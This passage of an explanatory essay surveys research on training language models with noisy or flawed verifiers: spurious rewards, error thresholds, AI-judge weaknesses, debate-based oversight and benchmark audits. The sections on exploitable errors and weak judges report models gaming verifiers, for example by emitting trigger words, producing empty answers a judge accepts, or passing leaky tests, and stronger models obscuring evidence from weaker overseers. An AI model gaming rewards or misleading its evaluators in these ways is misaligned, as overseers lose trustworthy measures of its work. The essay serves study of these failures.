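### Rewards from a coin toss

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers each question several times and a verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely. The verifier usually compares the final answer with a stored one or, if the answer is a program, runs it against a set of tests.

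Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the verifier with a series of worse ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model built for mathematics, and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. Before training, the model scored 49.4 per cent.

| What earned a reward | Gain after 300 training steps, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
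| The answer the model gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Rewarding 0.1, 30 or 70 per cent of answers at random, instead of 50 per cent, improved the model by similar amounts but at different speeds. Rewarding no answers left it unchanged.

A coin toss contains no information about which answers are correct, and Shao and colleagues argue that the improvement came instead from the model's existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code while it reasons, though it cannot run it. Before training, it did this in 65 per cent of its answers, and those answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the rest. After training on any of the uninformative rewards, it wrote code in about 90 per cent or more of its answers.

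This habit can account for only part of the gain, so training must have changed something else too. If answers with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, raising the share with code to 90 per cent would have brought overall accuracy to 57.6 per cent, and writing code every time would have brought it to 60.9 per cent. The model reached about 71 per cent.

The first version of the paper left the mechanism open. In the February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, which limits how far one update of the training algorithm can move the probability of a word. Suppose the limit is 20 per cent in either direction. A word with a probability of 0.9 can fall to the lower limit of 0.72, but it can't reach the upper limit of 1.08 because no probability exceeds 1. Random rewards push each word's probability up and down equally often. For a common word, clipping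 therefore cancels some of the downward pushes but none of the upward ones, so the model's common habits become more common.

Strengthening a model's habits helps only if those habits are good. Shao and colleagues found that random and incorrect rewards nearly always failed to improve models from two other families, Llama and OLMo, and sometimes made them worse. They suggest that these models had not learned to use code as effectively before reinforcement learning began.

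This experiment is the closest to Cooter and Kornhauser's question, but it involves no selective litigation. A coin flip decides the reward for every answer, good or bad, and training favours whatever was already common. Qwen's improvement is more like the record of judges who always choose strict liability and happen to work where it is the better rule.

### Whether the gains were real

Part of the gain may come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the accuracies in several reinforcement learning papers, including Shao and colleagues', with official or standardized results for the same models, and looked for mistakes in the evaluations. If an awkward prompt makes a model score below its real ability, training may only make up the difference. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to prompts, and that even an irrelevant prompt sometimes raises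 its starting score.

The test problems may also have been in the model's training data. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports a test in which researchers gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could supply the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B for 3.8 per cent. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards make the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

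*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this with newly generated calculation problems that could not have been in the training data. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards produced little change or small, unstable gains, and inverted rewards made its performance collapse. The original experiments also suggest this pattern. On a 2025 mathematics competition held after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

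But contamination doesn't explain every result. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another family. The paper also disputes the clipping explanation. In its analysis, clipping makes a model's output less varied but gives it no useful signal about what to learn, and less varied output does not by itself make a model more accurate. It cites experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not reliably improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it.

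*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a more recent experiment, suggests that the effect of training with random rewards depends on what the model can already do. It used OLMo-2 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of its training. Two checkpoints trained on identical answers and identical random rewards changed by different amounts. Another test replaced the questions with random strings of text. Training had a very different effect when the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem than when it appeared alone. The instruction could prompt useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforced.

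Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unsettled, because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. *Spurious Rewards* makes a less controversial practical recommendation, which is to test any new training method on several model families and compare it with random rewards. If a method improves on the untrained model but does no better than random rewards, the improvement isn't evidence that its evaluator can tell good answers from bad ones.

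### A threshold for noisy rewards

Most evaluators are better than a coin but still make mistakes. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether such mistakes only slow training down or change where it ends. Their answer depends on a quantity called Youden's index:

J = TPR − FPR

J is the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of correct answers that the verifier approves, minus the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers that it approves. In the model, training improves the answers when J is above zero, does nothing on average when J is zero, and makes the answers worse when J is below zero.

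A judge with accuracy q corresponds to a verifier that approves a share q of correct answers and 1 − q of wrong ones, so J = 2q − 1, which is zero when q is one half. The two thresholds are the same in this case, but they differ for evaluators that lean toward approving or rejecting. Suppose only 10 per cent of a model's answers are correct. A verifier that rejected everything would be 90 per cent accurate, but J would be zero and the model would learn nothing. One that approved 90 per cent of correct answers and 70 per cent of wrong ones would be only 36 per cent accurate, but J would be 0.2 and the model would improve. J depends only on how much more often the verifier approves correct answers than wrong ones, while overall accuracy also depends on the share of answers that are correct.

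Above the threshold, the prediction is much more optimistic than the one for courts, where judges with an accuracy of 0.6 leave the better rule at 60 per cent without selective litigation. With the equivalent J of 0.2, Rad and colleagues' equation predicts that the model will eventually give only correct answers:

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

Here p is the probability of a wrong answer, η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Each verdict moves p slightly instead of replacing the previous verdict, so the verifier's information accumulates, as it does when courts pool their rulings. The probability stops changing when it reaches zero, because the model no longer produces wrong answers for the verifier to approve by mistake. It also stops changing at one, because the model produces no correct answers for the verifier to reward, just as judges cannot adopt a rule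 that no lawyer proposes.

To test the threshold, Rad and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python programming problems. They ran each program against its tests and then changed some of the results at random. The table shows the trained model's accuracy on 594 other problems, averaged over five runs. The untrained model solved 12.8 per cent of them.

| Wrong programs approved (FPR) | Correct programs rejected | J | Accuracy after training |
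|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction every time. Random rewards, shown in the coin-toss row, did very little for this model on this task. In the last row, the model collapsed even though the verifier was only slightly worse than a coin toss. Part of the collapse may have a different cause, since the training software gave no reward to answers that exceeded the length limit, and a failing model may write longer answers.

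The results are less informative about where training ends up. Every run stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy ones were still behind, and Rad and colleagues say they can't tell whether those runs would have caught up. Their formulas imply that catching up could take a very long time. Late in training, dividing the remaining errors by ten requires about tripling the total number of steps if the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but multiplying it by ten if it sometimes does.

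In the two rows where J is 0.3, approving wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones. The equation predicts this order while most answers are wrong, as they were throughout this experiment, but the reverse once most are right. This table is therefore not good evidence that a strict verifier is always safer.

Many developers also penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that this penalty replaces the extreme outcomes with a stable mixture of right and wrong answers. A noisier verifier then permanently increases the share of wrong answers, which is closer to what happens in the court model.

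Other experiments confirm that training can withstand a lot of random noise, though not in every model. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent when all the rewards were correct. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed only 30 per cent, although J was 0.4.

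### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Rad and colleagues reversed verdicts at random, so the model could do nothing to make a mistaken approval more likely. Real verifiers often make the same mistake whenever an answer has a certain feature, and training then rewards that feature.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied such mistakes in simple tasks, using verifiers whose flaws the researchers had chosen. Gupta and Joshi report that the model solved 85.6 per cent of problems with a sound verifier. When the verifier also approved any answer containing the word "python", the model ended up solving 0.6 per cent. When it approved any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stopped rising at 64.3 per cent. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

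If a model seldom writes the trigger word, J is close to 1 at the start of training, and this initial value doesn't indicate that J will later fall. J falls as the model learns to exploit the word, and reaches zero once every wrong answer contains it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* therefore concludes that neither the error rate nor J is enough to predict the outcome of training.

AI judges have flaws of this kind even when nobody plants them. In one experiment in the survey, the judge tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning, and 94 per cent of the trained model's outputs came to consist only of the words "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

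This may be why real judges seem to need far more than 50 per cent accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81 per cent or less made a model worse than it had been before training, while those at 92 per cent or more improved it. Accuracy is only a rough guide, because the damage depends on whether the model can find the judge's mistakes and repeat them.

Some systematic errors do little harm for the same reason. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tests that let some wrong programs through. According to the survey, about 15 per cent of the untrained model's programs passed the original tests but failed stricter ones. On inspection, only about half of those were wrong. Training inflated the model's rewards by 8.4 points but barely changed its accuracy on other problems, and wrong programs did not become more common.

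That average hides problems with particular tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that researchers could identify in advance by inspecting the tests. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the wrongly approved programs.

Using a reliable verifier for only some training steps helps, but it may be needed often. In the trigger-word experiments, using one at every tenth step was enough to get a model past a plateau. Preventing a collapse required one at every second step, and even then the model kept writing the trigger word.

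### Filtering a model's own answers

Developers also use weak evaluators to choose training data. Models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote, and repeated training on it can degrade them, a problem called model collapse. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argued that verification makes it possible to keep improving models with synthetic data.

A short calculation shows what an imperfect filter can do. If developers keep only the answers that a verifier approves, the odds that an answer is correct change as follows:

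odds after filtering = odds before filtering × TPR / FPR

Suppose 60 per cent of a model's answers are correct, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and the verifier approves 80 per cent of correct answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. Keeping only the approved answers doubles the odds to 3 to 1, so 75 per cent of the remaining answers are correct. If a new model learned to match these answers and the verifier made fresh, independent errors, a second round would raise accuracy to 86 per cent. But if the verifier always approves the same kinds of wrong answer, those are the only wrong answers left after the first round, so a second round would remove nothing and accuracy would stay at 75 per cent.

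Later work has tried to do without an outside verifier. In one method, the model answers each question many times and is rewarded for matching its own most common answer. Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of one experiment only 37 per cent of these majority answers were right, but 92 per cent of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers varied, so even when the most common answer was wrong, most of the others were different wrong answers and correctly earned no reward. The method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a set of competition problems from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent.

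Rewarding a model for matching the majority of its own answers can undermine itself as it succeeds, because the answers become more alike and wrong ones start to match a wrong majority and earn rewards. In a longer run reported elsewhere, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80 to 48 per cent within about 260 steps, while the rewards themselves kept rising. Average scores can also hide losses. Across three models, this kind of training left average accuracy flat or higher, but the models lost the ability to solve 21.6 per cent of problems and learned to solve only 0.7 per cent.

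In one study in the survey, obtaining correct outside labels for 20 per cent of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose at random. Such targeting is perhaps the nearest machine-learning counterpart to selective litigation, though the labels also had to be correct.

Another study used a verifier whose approvals were correct only 25 to 39 per cent of the time. Giving approved answers extra weight in the majority vote improved the results for all 15 combinations of model and test. Discarding rejected answers made the results worse. The verdicts contained some information, but too little to justify discarding answers.

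### Weak judges and stronger models

A weak evaluator might judge a stronger model better if it could question that model or hear a second one argue against it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compared these arrangements. In consultancy, one AI model argues for an answer while a weaker AI judge questions it. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the judge picks an answer.

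Judges were more accurate after debates than after hearing a consultant. This comparison may overstate the benefit of debate, because the researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. On tasks about an article that only the debaters could read, debate was not significantly better than letting the judge answer alone without the article.

The study also included "open" versions, in which the stronger model chooses its own side. In these, a weak judge was less likely to reinforce a wrong answer under debate than under consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that experiments with human judges also favour debate, and that many of the human mistakes in consultancies came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence. In the oversight pipeline, a model that contests its own bad marks acts as a consultant, since the evaluator hears only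 one side.

The advantage of the stronger model may grow as it improves. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) mentions work by Engels and colleagues on how the chance of successful oversight changes with the capability gap between overseer and system. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which a verifier without a reference answer correctly rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17 per cent from a stronger one. The verifier also rejected 49 per cent of correct answers to the hardest questions, compared with 0.6 per cent of correct answers to the easiest.

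Something similar can happen during training. Researchers trained a model on a weak judge's verdicts on medical answers. Among the marking-scheme items that the judge newly credited to the model, the share credited wrongly grew from 39 to 65 per cent. A stronger judge showed no such trend. Even so, other judges, who did not use the marking scheme, preferred the original model's answers on 78 per cent of the questions. The scheme left out something they valued, and a more accurate judge could not correct that.

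### Judges that share their mistakes

The errors of AI judges may be more closely correlated than Hossain and colleagues found. In one study in the survey, nine leading AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones, which by the earlier formula implies a correlation of about 0.44 instead of 0.21. At 0.44, no number of judges would provide more information than 2.3 independent ones. More sophisticated methods for combining their votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap to independent voting.

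The result depends on what counts as a shared error. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will often agree even if they have nothing else in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* therefore measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. With four options, three of them wrong, models with no shared tendencies would match a third of the time. But unrelated models could match more often than that if one wrong option is more plausible than the others.

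*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* uses a measure of similarity that also accounts for how confident the models are in each answer. It finds that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, a broader form of models' known tendency to favour their own answers. A similar judge is therefore a poor supervisor, because it will tend to approve the misconceptions it shares with the model.

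### Two audits of stored answers

A benchmark is a set of problems with stored tests or answers that developers use to compare models. It works like an archive of verdicts, since one mistake in it affects every model evaluated on it. In 2026, audits of two widely used benchmarks found that mistakes were common, although experts had checked both before release.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model must fix a fault without seeing the tests used to grade its fix. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept 500 that seemed sound. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 of these problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each one. They found that at least 82 of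 the problems (59.4 per cent) had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned.

These 82 problems make up 16 per cent of the benchmark. If the rest of the benchmark was sound, an audit of 138 problems chosen at random would have found only about 23 flawed ones. Using the model's failures to choose which problems to audit found more than three times as many.

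A model's failures are useful for finding bad tests only if the model is good. Suppose 10 per cent of a benchmark's stored answers are wrong, and models never match them. A model that solves 10 per cent of the problems disagrees with almost every stored answer, and only 11 per cent of these disagreements involve a mistake in the benchmark. For a model that solves 90 per cent, 53 per cent do. When weak models are tested, the benchmark's mistakes therefore look like difficult problems, and they stand out only once models can solve most of the sound problems.

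An audit of failures also can't find tests that accept wrong programs, because those programs count as successes. Gupta and Joshi report a separate study that looked for such tests by attacking them directly. For 28.5 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it sampled, the study found a program known to be wrong that passed the tests.

OpenAI recommended the benchmark SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, OpenAI later audited it too and found serious problems in about 30 per cent of its 731 public tasks, including tests that were again too strict.

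FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organization Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid but had people check them before changing any scores. Epoch released the corrected version on 12 June, and its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* states that this version addressed errors in 42 per cent of problems. Of the original 350 problems, Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, according to systems-analysis.ru.

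Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the correction, while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. A wrong stored answer lowers every capable model's score by about the same amount, so it distorts estimates of the models' abilities more than it distorts comparisons between them.

Wrong stored answers can do more damage in training. In one study in the survey, researchers replaced correct answers with wrong ones that the model tended to give. Accuracy fell by about 1.5 points when they replaced 10 per cent of the answers and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them. A statistical correction for noise failed even when they supplied the true error rate, and only rechecking the answers helped.

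Auditors need less knowledge to remove mistakes than to correct them. Suppose reviewers had tossed a coin to decide whether to remove each of OpenAI's 138 problems. On average, they would have removed 41 of the 82 flawed problems and 28 sound ones, and the flawed share of the whole benchmark would have fallen from 16.4 to 9.5 per cent. The choice of which problems to challenge would have improved the benchmark without any judgement from the reviewers, as in Cooter and Kornhauser's model. But Epoch corrected most of its flawed problems instead of removing them, and a coin toss could not have supplied the corrections.
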